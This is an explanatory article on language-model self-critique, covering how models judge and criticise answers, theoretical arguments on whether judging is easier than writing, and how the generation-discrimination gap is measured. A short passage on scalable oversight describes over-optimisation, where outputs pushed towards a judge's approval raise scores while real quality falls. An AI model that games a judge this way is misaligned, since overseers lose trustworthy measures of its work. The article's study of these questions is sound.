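# Self-critique by language models for logic, relevance and factual accuracy

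## Writing, judging and criticising: three abilities of one model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. In training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Because questions, instructions and essays are all text, one model can then do several jobs. It can write an answer to a question, which researchers call generation. It can decide whether a given answer is good, or which of several answers is best, which they call discrimination or judging. It can also write a critique, which describes a particular flaw in a given answer. A self-critique is a critique of an answer that the same model wrote.

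The generation-discrimination gap is how much better a model is at judging answers to a task than at writing them. If a model has this gap, a developer might use its judgements to improve on its first answers without a human marker or reference material. Researchers still dispute how often this works.

### One token at a time

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some input text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text, and starts again with the longer text as input. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, a paper on training models to check solutions, write the probability of a whole answer *y* to an input *x* as a product over its *T* tokens:

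$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. The model gives each token *i* a raw score $z_i$, and the token's probability is proportional to $\exp(z_i/\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the temperature. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable. At zero, the model always picks the top-scoring token, so the same question gets the same answer every time. Above zero, repeated runs can give different answers for a judge to choose from.

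The model picks each token before it has written the later ones, and it does not go back to erase any. Models that reason at length before answering can change course to some extent by writing that an earlier line was wrong, but they also produce that reasoning one token at a time.

### King Steve in every role

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to write summaries and find fault with them. One of their examples is a story about a quiet king who never seems to give orders and does whatever needs doing himself. The narrator ends by thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve," the default character in the video game Minecraft. The example covers five tasks, based on a question about the story's setting.

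| Job | Input | Output in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Story and question | A medieval kingdom; the king is the main character, good and active; the narrator is a child who wonders why he is so different |
| Verdict | Story, question, answer | Yes, the answer has a flaw |
| Critique | Story, question, answer | "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." |
| Verdict on the critique | All of the above | Yes, the critique is helpful |
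| Revised answer | Story, question, answer, critique | A medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft; the rest as before |

A rewriter can learn from the bare verdict only that something is wrong. The critique specifies what to add, and the revision adds it and changes almost nothing else. The sentences about the king's character and the curious child stay in, although they have little to do with the setting. Rewriting an answer is called refinement, and Saunders and colleagues also had their models refine answers directly, without a critique.

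The researchers trained each model on all these tasks together so that it could use what it learned from writing when criticising. The input for a critique contains the passage, the question and the answer, followed by a request to write a critique if there is one to make. The model answers "Yes" or "No" and, after a "Yes", writes the critique. To collect critiques, the researchers supplied the "Yes", so the model had to criticise even a perfect answer. The existence of a critique is therefore not evidence of a flaw. Identifying real flaws requires separate judgments of whether the answer has flaws and whether the critique is helpful.

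A model can also criticise without special training for it. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, define this ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries". They prompted Google's PaLM-2 to write critiques by including a few worked examples in its input. In one problem, a shopper with a $2 coupon buys two packs of razors in a buy-one-get-one-free sale. Each pack holds four razors and costs $4, and the question asks for the price per razor. PaLM-2 counted the price of both packs and answered 75 cents. When prompted to critique this answer, the same model pointed out that the second pack was free, calculated 25 cents and marked the answer incorrect.

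That input doesn't have to identify the answer as PaLM-2's own work. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues note in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that language models typically have no explicit way to tell text they wrote from text somebody else supplied. The "self" in self-critique describes how the researcher set up the experiment, and the model may have no access to that information.

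### Getting a verdict out of a text generator

The simplest method treats the verdict as one more token. A prompt ends with a yes-or-no question about the answer, and the researcher reads off the probabilities that the model assigns to the two replies. Saunders and colleagues compute

$$\text{score} = \frac{\Pr[\text{Yes}]}{\Pr[\text{Yes}] + \Pr[\text{No}]}$$

which gives a graded number where a sampled word would give only one of two values. The wording fixes what a high number means. Their question is whether the answer has flaws, so a high score is bad news. Zhang and colleagues ask whether the answer is correct, and there a high probability of "Yes" is good news.

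Kadavath and colleagues give the model a question (who was the first president of the United States?), a proposed answer, and the choices "(A) True" and "(B) False". They call the probability the model assigns to (A) P(True). Lettered choices avoid a problem with free wording, where probability is split between phrasings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". In a variant, the model first sees five of its own attempts at the question, labelled as brainstormed ideas, and then judges one of them.

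A judge can also write out its reasoning before the verdict. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to do this, sampled 32 lines of reasoning for each solution, and averaged the probability of a "Yes" verdict across them. In one test problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution being judged overlooked the word "each" and took the 20% off $10 instead of $20. A standard verifier, which outputs a score without writing any reasoning, gave this solution 0.999. The reasoning verifier recalculated the price of the bundle and gave it 0.0015.

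When quality comes in degrees, a scale makes more sense than yes or no. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt for step-by-step analysis followed by a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Most systems use the score that the model prints, but an average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, can separate answers that would otherwise tie. For example, 7 may be the likeliest score for two answers, while the remaining probability leans towards 8 for one and towards 6 for the other. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the two methods on sets of paired responses where people had marked the better one. Using the average identified the human favourite more accurately in 92 of 120 comparisons.

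Wang and colleagues also found that written reasoning often made scores worse. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the reasoning raised accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3% on one test set. They argue that once a judge has written out one line of argument, it is committed to that argument and the spread of its scores collapses. This appears to conflict with the streaming example, though the set-ups differ a good deal. Zhang and colleagues trained their verifier to reason about mathematics and averaged over many lines of argument, which may restore some of the lost spread. Wang and colleagues prompted ready-made models, most of them small, and had each reason only once.

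A judge can also compare two answers and name the better one. This is usually done twice with the order swapped, because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o did better with such comparisons, while the smaller models often did better scoring one answer at a time. A judge can also pick from a longer list. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, sampled several answers from a model at a temperature of 0.7, then gave them to the same model as numbered options and asked it, at temperature zero, for the number of the best one. Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *AutoReply*, judged a dialogue message indirectly, by the probability the model gave to replies that would signal a bad message.

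All of these count as "the model's judgement", but the reasoning results show that they can disagree. Any finding about how well a model judges therefore depends partly on how the model was asked.

### Off the point, inconsistent, or false

The three flaws in an answer that matter most here are irrelevance, internal incoherence and factual inaccuracy. The question of which sea the Danube flows into can serve as an example.

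The answer "The Danube rises in the Black Forest and passes through four capital cities" would be true but irrelevant, because it doesn't answer the question.

The answer "The Danube ends in the Black Sea, so a barge that follows it to its mouth comes out in the Adriatic" is incoherent because its conclusion contradicts its premise. Internal coherence also requires each step to follow from the earlier ones, so an answer can be incoherent without contradicting itself. The term "non sequitur" can mean either a step that the premises do not support or an irrelevant remark.

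A statement can be coherent but false, as in "The Danube flows east across Europe and empties into the Caspian Sea, so a barge that leaves Vienna and keeps going downstream will end up there." This answers the question, and the conclusion follows from the premise, but the Danube does not empty into the Caspian Sea.

To catch irrelevance, a judge has to compare the answer with the question. It can find the contradiction by reading the answer alone, but to catch the Caspian error it must know some geography or have a source to check. A model could therefore be a good judge of one kind of fault and a poor judge of another.

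The people OpenAI hired to write critiques used similar categories. They labelled flaws in a summary as coverage (relevant information is missing), accuracy (the information is wrong), coherence (the summary is confusing or nonsensical) or other. The missing video game is a coverage flaw, which belongs with relevance, although here a relevant fact was left out rather than an irrelevant one put in.

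### Where the idea came from

Early work on critiques was mainly about helping people find flaws in model answers. Developers train models partly on human ratings, which are only as good as the raters' ability to see what is wrong. OpenAI's announcement of the work by Saunders and colleagues, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), gives spotting every bug in a large body of code or every factual error in a long essay as examples of what raters may struggle to do. If raters regularly miss some kind of error, training can push a model towards answers that look good but contain that error. Researchers looking for a remedy call their field scalable oversight, meaning the supervision of models on work that people cannot easily check.

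Several earlier proposals had AI systems assist the human evaluator. In debate, models argue against each other in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into pieces and gives the pieces to AI assistants. In recursive reward modelling, people train models on easier tasks, then use those models to help evaluate harder ones. Saunders and colleagues tried a simple form of this help, in which the model points out a flaw and the human decides whether it is real. They assumed that confirming a reported bug is easier than finding it. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay defending OpenAI's strategy, bases recursive reward modelling on the broader principle that evaluation is easier than generation.

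For this purpose, a model must be able to tell a bad answer from a good one and explain the fault to a person. Saunders and colleagues therefore studied the gaps between three abilities: generating, discriminating and critiquing. They credit Alex Gray with coining the name "generator-discriminator gap".

The later term "generator-validator gap" sounds similar but emphasises inconsistency. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, use it for cases in which a model gives a response and then rejects it when asked to validate it. Such inconsistency does not mean that the model judges better than it writes. In an example from *RankAlign* (2025), a model's most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", which is correct, yet the model answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

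### The argument in four premises

Getting better answers from a model by way of its own judgement depends on four claims.

1. **The model judges well enough to help.** It has to rate the king Steve summary below one that mentions the game, and to make distinctions like that often enough that acting on its verdicts beats accepting its first answer. Luo and colleagues raise an obvious puzzle about this: a model that was aware of a flaw should not have written it in the first place.

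2. **The model can state what it notices.** A low score for the summary has to come with something like "the setting is a video game", specific enough for a person to check or a rewriter to use.

3. **Verdicts and critiques can be turned into better outputs.** A developer can sample *N* answers and keep the one that the judge scores highest, a procedure called best-of-*N*. The model can rewrite its answer in the light of a critique. Or the developer can train the model on its own judgements, so that later answers come out better from the start.

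4. **The judgement tracks real quality and not mere appearance.** A judge that rewards fluent, confident prose would be happy with the Caspian answer. When a developer pushes outputs too hard towards such a judge's approval, the scores rise while real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Not every use needs all four premises. Best-of-*N* can work with a judge that cannot explain its verdicts, so the second premise hardly matters there. A person supervising the model on work too hard to check unaided does need the explanation. The fourth premise matters for every use, and the judge's own scores cannot establish it, because a judge that mistakes polish for quality will report an improvement whether or not there is one.

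## Why judging might be easier than writing, and why it might not

Several theoretical arguments, from computer science, statistics and the way a language model produces text, suggest that a model should judge answers better than it writes them. Each argument holds only for some tasks.

### Checking a solution and finding one

The standard example from computer science is a puzzle called 3-SAT. It consists of variables that can be true or false and a list of conditions, each involving three of them:

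$$(a \lor b \lor \lnot c) \land (\lnot a \lor c \lor d) \land (\lnot b \lor \lnot c \lor \lnot d)$$

The symbols mean "or" (∨), "and" (∧) and "not" (¬). A solution makes at least one item true in every bracket. You can check that *a* true, *b* false, *c* true, *d* false is a solution by reading along the line, and a puzzle twice as long takes about twice as long to check. Finding a solution can be much harder. A puzzle with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false. Clever methods skip most of them, but on the worst puzzles the running time of every known method grows exponentially with the number of variables.

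P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. A fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, which would mean that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

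The OpenAI team behind the king Steve example used this as an analogy for supervising models. The human supervisor is like a computer limited to fast calculations, and the model is like one without limits. If people train the model by writing answers for it to imitate, it can learn to solve only the problems they can solve themselves, which corresponds to P. If they rate the model's answers instead, they only have to check them, which corresponds to NP. Critiques extend this, because a rater can accept an answer when the critic fails to produce a flaw that the rater can confirm.

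The same team expected the gap to vary a lot between tasks, and gave hash functions as an example. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. The obvious way to check a claim about a file's hash is to compute the hash and compare, which takes as much work as producing it, so there is no gap. The reverse task is to find a file with a given hash. Checking a candidate still takes one calculation, but with a good hash function, finding a match may take more attempts than all the world's computers could make.

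With unlimited time, a perfect checker could always serve as a writer by testing one candidate after another. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training models for tasks that have no exact test, concludes that the gap between checking and writing is the time this search takes. For an essay or a poem, the judge can only estimate quality. Picking the candidates it rates highest raises the average quality but doesn't guarantee that any particular pick is good.

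The analogy covers only part of ordinary writing. It concerns how hard the worst cases get as problems grow, and a question about the Danube isn't that kind of problem. Even for 3-SAT, a working combination proves that a puzzle has a solution, but nobody knows a quick general way to check the claim that it has none.

The argument that judging is easier also works best when few answers are correct. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that writing is harder than checking when there is a single correct answer, provided P ≠ NP, but that writing gets easier as the number of correct answers grows, while determining exactly which answers are correct may still be hard. For example, a writer asked for two graphs (networks of points and links) with different structures can draw two with different numbers of links. A judge given two graphs with equal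 numbers of links may need much more work to tell whether they are the same graph drawn differently.

Formal grammars, the rule systems that define programming languages, show the same dependence on the task. In a survey titled *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry*, the independent researcher Peyrichou (2026) notes that a program can easily produce grammatical strings by applying the rules at random. Recognising whether a given string is grammatical takes more work, and for the most powerful grammars no method always works. But random grammatical strings are useless, and once the writer has to express a particular meaning or satisfy a particular form, writing can become as hard as recognition or harder. Judging therefore tends to be easier than writing when a question is tightly specified, but writing can be easier when a request is open-ended.

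### Errors as failures of classification

A statistical argument comes from research on hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Their theorem concerns a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not trained further. They divide a set of plausible strings into valid strings *V* and errors *E*. The training text follows a distribution *p* that gives probability only to valid strings, and the model learns its own distribution *p̂*. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that *p̂* gives to strings in *E*.

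Kalai and colleagues then define a classification test called "Is-It-Valid". Half the test items are valid strings drawn from *p*, and half are errors drawn uniformly from *E*. The classifier is the model's own probability with a cut-off: it accepts a string *x* if *p̂*(*x*) > 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. If err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of test items that it classifies wrongly, then

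$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$$

where *A* is the set of strings that the classifier accepts. The first correction is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. If valid strings are plentiful, it can cancel the bound altogether. The second correction, *δ*, is the difference between how often the model writes strings from *A* and how often they occur in the training distribution. It measures calibration, and ordinary pretraining tends to make it small.

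The proof treats accepted and rejected strings separately. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|*E*| under the model but makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err<sub>iiv</sub>. Among rejected strings, only the valid ones count as mistakes. The model gives rejected strings about as much total probability as the training distribution does, with *δ* measuring the mismatch. Each rejected valid string has a probability of at most 1/|*E*| under the model, so together they have at most |*V*|/|*E*|, and the rest of the model's probability on rejected strings must fall on errors.

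Suppose users ask equally often for the birthdays of ten people. The model has learned eight of the dates perfectly. For the other two, it has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. The version of the theorem that includes questions counts valid and wrong answers per question, so each question here has one correct date and 364 wrong ones.

- **Classification:** The cut-off is 1/364. For the two unknown birthdays, every date has probability 1/365, so the classifier rejects them all, including the correct ones. It misclassifies a fifth of the valid half of the test, and err<sub>iiv</sub> = 0.1.
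- **Calibration:** The model writes accepted answers 80% of the time, and they make up 80% of the training distribution, so *δ* = 0.
- **Result:** The bound is 2 × 0.1 − 1/364, or about 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 19.9%.

If the model instead says "I don't know" for the two unknown birthdays, it makes no errors. The inequality still holds because *δ* rises to 0.2, since the model now says "I don't know" a fifth of the time and that answer never appears in this example's training distribution. The theorem therefore implies that a well-calibrated base model will make errors when the training data gives no way to tell the true facts from the false ones, but not that every model must hallucinate. Birthdays are like this because they follow no pattern. According to Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base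 model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

The theorem doesn't show that such a model can judge answers well. Its classifier is a cut-off on probabilities, and the model may behave quite differently when asked a yes-or-no question about an answer. The factor of two also doesn't measure how much easier judging is than writing. On the two unknown birthdays alone, the classifier is wrong half the time and the writer 99.7% of the time, but both rates come from not knowing the dates, and judging can't recover them. If the classifier made no mistakes, the inequality would put no lower limit on the writer's errors, but the model could still write badly.

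### One choice against many

A more direct argument that judging is easier comes from how models produce text. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, point out that a verdict usually requires one choice among very few tokens, while the difficulty of writing an answer compounds with each token. If each step of a 50-step solution had an independent 99% chance of being right, and the model could never correct a mistake, the whole solution would be right only about 61% of the time. They also cite a general machine learning result that learning the boundary between two classes is usually easier than learning the full distribution of the data. For example, telling French from Spanish takes much less knowledge than writing either language.

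A short verdict can still require a lot of work. To approve a 50-step solution correctly, a judge has to be right about all 50 steps, even if it outputs a single token. The judge's advantage over the writer is that it can see the complete answer, whereas the writer had to choose the earlier lines before the later ones existed.

Kalai and colleagues also doubt that writing one word at a time explains much about errors. People speak one word at a time too, and the theorem applies to any model that fits the distribution of text, however it produces its output. A model can also use extra text to avoid mistakes. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered either two or three when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. This kind of reasoning does some of the judge's work during writing, which could shrink the gap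 in difficulty between writing and judging.

These details help answer the objection that a model able to detect a flaw would not have written it. Sometimes the flaw becomes apparent only later, as when an answer begins with a total and the working below it arrives at a different one. Random sampling can also produce errors. A model that gives "Adriatic" a probability of 10% and "Black Sea" 90% will still write "Adriatic" about one time in ten when sampling at a temperature of one, and may well reject that answer when checking it.

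A model can sometimes judge answers that it can't produce, despite the related objection that it would have nothing to compare them with. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes an experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. The researchers trained judges based on Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of valid and invalid routes. Some of these judges scored a route using the probability that the model itself gave to it. They told valid routes from invalid ones perfectly on the training graphs and almost perfectly on new ones, but the same models could not generate a correct route for any of the graphs.

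This is possible because a judge only has to score the valid route higher than the invalid one. The model might write any of a huge number of routes, so it can still be very unlikely to write either of these. But the judges learned from labelled pairs, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary model would judge routes this well without such training.

The original objection still largely applies to simple facts. If training has led a model to associate the Danube with the Caspian Sea, the association that led it to write a false sentence may also lead it to approve that sentence.

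### Writing without understanding

West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed roughly the opposite hypothesis. People usually have to understand a kind of text before they can write it expertly. Generative models, however, train directly on reproducing expert work, which rewards understanding only where it helps with reproduction. A model might therefore be able to write things that it does not understand. To make this testable, West and colleagues predicted that if a person and a model write equally well, the person should do clearly better on tests of understanding.

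In the selection test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote answers for 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summarisation and common-sense reasoning. Crowdworkers judged whether these answers and the human-written reference answers were acceptable. Models and people then did the same tasks as multiple-choice questions. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them. Both models did so on seven datasets.

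The difference grew when the wrong options were harder to rule out. On XSUM, a news summarisation dataset, GPT-4 chose the correct summary 100% of the time when the alternatives were unrelated to the article, but 19% of the time when they contained subtle errors. People remained accurate. The researchers created the subtly wrong summaries by swapping up to two names or other specifics in the article and having GPT-4 summarise the altered text. GPT-4 was therefore comparing a human-written summary with its own writing, so a preference for its own style might explain part of the fall.

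In the second test, a model wrote a text and then answered questions about it. For example, it wrote an article based on a summary, then had to pick the best summary of that article from several options. The models often answered wrongly, and people who read the same texts did better. The researchers assumed, without testing it, that people would score almost perfectly on texts they had written themselves.

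Some of the errors given as examples are debatable. In one story, GPT-4 wrote that three friends built a house after "years of saving money and sketching designs", and that one of them, Bob, sketched the design. When asked how many times Bob sketched the house, it answered once. The researchers counted this as wrong because of the earlier years of sketching, but a human reader might give the same answer.

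The hypothesis is also compatible with a generation-discrimination gap, because a model can judge worse than people do and still judge better than it writes. West and colleagues asked GPT-4 for texts that met strict constraints, such as a ten-word sentence whose third, seventh and tenth words were "soft", "beach" and "math". It was often better at judging whether its text met the constraints than at meeting them, as the computational argument would predict. All these figures describe models from 2023 and don't show how accurate current ones are, but they are still a reason not to treat fluent writing as evidence of good judgement.

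### When producing new examples is the easier task

Mathematicians have also found settings where producing valid strings is easier than working out which strings are valid. In 1967 Mark Gold described a game in which an opponent secretly picks a language, meaning a set of strings, from a known list. The opponent reveals the language's strings one by one, eventually showing all of them. The player sees no strings from outside the language and gets no feedback. Gold proved that for many lists, no player can be sure of eventually settling on the right language. Dana Angluin later characterised the lists where success can be guaranteed, and they are very limited.

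Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, asked the player to produce a new member of the language instead of naming the language. They proved that a player can always reach a point after which every answer is correct, as long as the possible languages are all infinite and can be numbered first, second, third and so on.

A simplified version of one of their examples uses whole numbers instead of strings. The secret language is either all whole numbers, including negative ones, or all whole numbers from some starting point upwards. Suppose the player has seen every number from −5 to 100. Producing a new member is easy, because 101 must belong to the language. Naming the language is much harder. If the player guesses that it starts at −5, the opponent can reveal −6. If the player switches to −6, the opponent can reveal −7, and this can go on for ever.

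In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to judging. In their version, the language is the set of all true statements, and a detector must eventually decide whether a model's outputs include anything false. They proved that a detector can do this exactly when a player can identify the language, which is impossible for most lists from true examples alone. If the detector also sees false statements labelled as false, detection becomes possible for every such list. In the number example, labelling −6 as a non-member would settle the question.

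This detector has to certify everything the model can output, which is much more demanding than grading one answer. Developers also supply something like labelled errors when they train models on human ratings. So the result is mainly a reason to give judges examples of bad answers, and it doesn't rule out useful judging.

The writer's success in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game is also limited, because the writer can win without covering all the valid answers. A player who always adds one to the largest number seen so far will never produce −6, even if −6 is valid. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) considers generators that must avoid invalid strings and also cover the full range of valid ones. It proves that, for most lists, no generator in a large class that includes next-token predictors can do both. Giving the generator labelled errors again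 removes the obstacle. Writing is easier in these games partly because the writer can keep to safe answers, whereas a judge must assess any answer it receives.

In *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, Li, Raman and Tewari (2024) compared generation with prediction, which means learning to label strings as members or non-members of a language. They found that some collections of languages allow generation but not prediction, while others allow prediction but not generation.

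Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026), in *PAC Learning to Sample*, found a similar split when computing time is limited. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they describe a collection where a program can efficiently learn to produce valid examples but can't feasibly learn to classify them if an adversary chooses the examples. Learning to classify is feasible if the examples are random. They also describe a collection where a program can efficiently learn to classify examples but not to produce valid ones. That proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create.

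These models of learning leave out most of what matters in practice, so they can't predict how well a particular language model will judge. But they do show that judging isn't always easier than writing.

### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

Davidson and colleagues argue that researchers have used one term for at least three different gaps. One of these, the factual gap, is the difference between recalling something and recognising it. A model might fail to answer "What is the capital of France?" but correctly confirm that the capital is Paris. Researchers can measure this gap objectively and trace it to particular training data. In Davidson and colleagues' experiments, models learned to verify new facts before they could produce them.

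A computational gap arises when finding a solution takes more work than checking it, as in 3-SAT. Researchers can compare a model's results with known solutions, but the skills involved seem to draw on many scattered training examples, so the gap's origin is hard to trace.

An aesthetic gap exists when a person or model can recognise quality they can't produce. Many people can admire Shakespeare's prose but can't write like him, and language models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own but be unable to match it. This kind of gap is the hardest to study because quality has no objective measure and the gap's source in the training data is probably even more diffuse.

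These kinds only partly match the three flaws of irrelevance, incoherence and inaccuracy. Factual accuracy corresponds to the factual gap, and checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises is closest to the computational gap. Relevance is harder to place because it often takes taste to decide whether a true detail belongs in a summary, but not to notice that an answer about the Danube never names a sea.

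## How the gap is measured

The percentage of questions a model answers correctly is not comparable with the percentage of those answers it judges correctly. If a model answers 40% of questions correctly and judges 74% of its answers correctly, the difference does not show that it judges better than it writes. Random guessing is right half the time on a yes-or-no verdict, but only about once in 365 attempts when the question asks for a person's birthday. The verdict score also depends on how many of the answers are correct, since a judge that accepts every answer scores 90% when 90% of them are correct.

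Davidson and colleagues deal with this by subtracting the score that a judge could get by always giving the likelier verdict. If a share *α* of the candidate answers is wrong, the corrected score is

$$(1-\alpha)\,T + \alpha N - \max(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha)$$

Here *T* is the true positive rate, the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and *N* is the true negative rate, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. When 10% of the candidates are wrong, the judge must be more than 90% accurate to score above zero. The result also depends on which wrong answers the researcher supplies. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France more easily than "London".

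### Filtering answers with an imperfect judge

For self-critique, the practical question is whether acting on the verdicts improves the answers. Suppose a developer discards every answer that the judge rejects. If a share *p* of the answers is right, the judge lets through a share *pT* that is right and a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *N*) that is wrong. Accuracy among the remaining answers is therefore

$$\frac{pT}{pT + (1-p)(1-N)}$$

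If a judge with *T* = 0.8 and *N* = 0.7 reviews 1,000 answers, of which 400 are right, it accepts 320 of the right answers and 180 of the 600 wrong ones. Of the 500 accepted answers, 64% are right, compared with 40% of the original 1,000.

In another case, the writer is much better but the judge is poor at catching errors, with *p* = 0.9, *T* = 0.8 and *N* = 0.3. The judge accepts 720 of the 900 right answers and 70 of the 100 wrong ones. Only 75% of its verdicts are correct, yet accuracy among the accepted answers rises from 90% to about 91%. Most of the judge's mistakes are rejections of right answers, which the developer can make up for by sampling again.

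Filtering helps whenever the accuracy afterwards is greater than *p*. Dividing both sides of that inequality by *p* and rearranging gives

$$T > pT + (1-p)(1-N) \;\;\Longleftrightarrow\;\; T > 1-N \;\;\Longleftrightarrow\;\; T + N > 1$$

Filtering answers through a judge raises accuracy if the judge accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. This condition doesn't depend on the writer's accuracy, so a judge can help without being more accurate than the writer. Nor does being more accurate than the writer guarantee that a judge helps. If the writer is right 10% of the time and the judge rejects 90% of answers at random, the judge's verdicts are correct 82% of the time, but the accuracy of the accepted answers stays at 10%.

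*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls the improvement from filtering "verifier gain" and measures it across 144 pairings of a writer and a judge. The writer could try up to ten times until the judge accepted an answer. The formula predicted the measured improvements, more accurately with ten attempts than with three. Across 21 models, those that solved more problems were also more accurate judges. When judging their own answers, however, they accepted a larger share of the wrong ones than weaker solvers did, and filtering helped them no more.

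A model that judges well can still show a small gain, because it may have done some of the judging while writing. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained almost nothing from judging their finished answers.

The two rates depend on the writer as well as the judge. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's solutions. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. It therefore accepted 83% of the stronger model's wrong solutions, so filtering them helps only if the judge accepts more than 83% of the right ones. The study found that weak writers made more surface errors, such as contradicting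 themselves, while strong writers tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

Differences in question difficulty also complicate the measurement. Suppose a writer always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong. A judge that recognises the hard questions could accept every answer to the easy ones and reject the rest, giving *T* = *N* = 1. This is useful if the model may decline to answer. If it must answer every question, the judge can't improve accuracy, because the writer never gives both a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

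### Best of several answers to one question

For this reason, Saunders and colleagues measured judging by best-of-*N*, which compares answers to the same question. (To keep *N* for the rejection rate, *n* stands for the number of samples below.) They defined three quantities:

- **G** is the average quality of a single answer.
- **D** is the average quality when the model writes *n* answers and keeps the one that its judge scores highest.
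- **C** is the same with critiques in place of scores. The model writes a critique of each answer, a person rates how valid and severe each critique is, and the answer with the least damaging critique wins.

The generation-discrimination gap is D − G, and the discrimination-critique gap is D − C. People or an automatic check score the winning answers, so the judge that picked them does not also score them.

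The main results used *n* = 2. With a yes-or-no judge that breaks ties at random, this measure has a simple link to the two rates. If both answers are right or both are wrong, the choice makes no difference. A mixed pair comes up with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), assuming that the answers are independent and the questions equally hard. The judge picks the right answer from it with probability

$$TN + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[T(1-N) + (1-T)N\big] = \frac{T+N}{2}$$

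because it chooses at random when it accepts both or rejects both. A random pick would succeed half the time, so the gain in accuracy is

$$D - G = p(1-p)(T+N-1)$$

The gap is again positive exactly when *T* + *N* > 1. In the first example, the gain is 12 points, half the gain from filtering with the same judge.

Saunders and colleagues also reported win rates, meaning how often people preferred the selected answer to an ordinary one. With *n* samples, even a perfect judge can reach a win rate of at most 1 − 1/(2*n*), or 75% with two samples. That ceiling follows if the ordinary answer is drawn at random from the same two, because half the time it is the selected answer itself, which counts as half a win. When answers are simply right or wrong, a win rate of 52% corresponds to an accuracy gain of four percentage points, so win rates close to 50% can reflect larger improvements than they seem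 to.

Saunders and colleagues consistently found a positive D − G gap, except where a model could not do the task at all. A positive gap is easy to achieve, because the gap is negative only if the judge does worse than picking at random. Their judges were also trained on human verdicts, so we can't infer how well a judge without that training would do.

### Reweighting a model's answers

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a definition that covers filtering and softer uses of a score. Let *f*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model writes answer *y* to question *x*, and let *û*(*x*, *y*) be the judge's score for it. A weight function *w* turns scores into weights, which produce a new distribution over answers:

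$$f_w(y \mid x) \;\propto\; f(y \mid x)\, w(\hat u(x,y))$$

The gap is *J*(*f<sub>w</sub>*) − *J*(*f*), where *J* is average true quality. Filtering is the special case in which *w* is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it.

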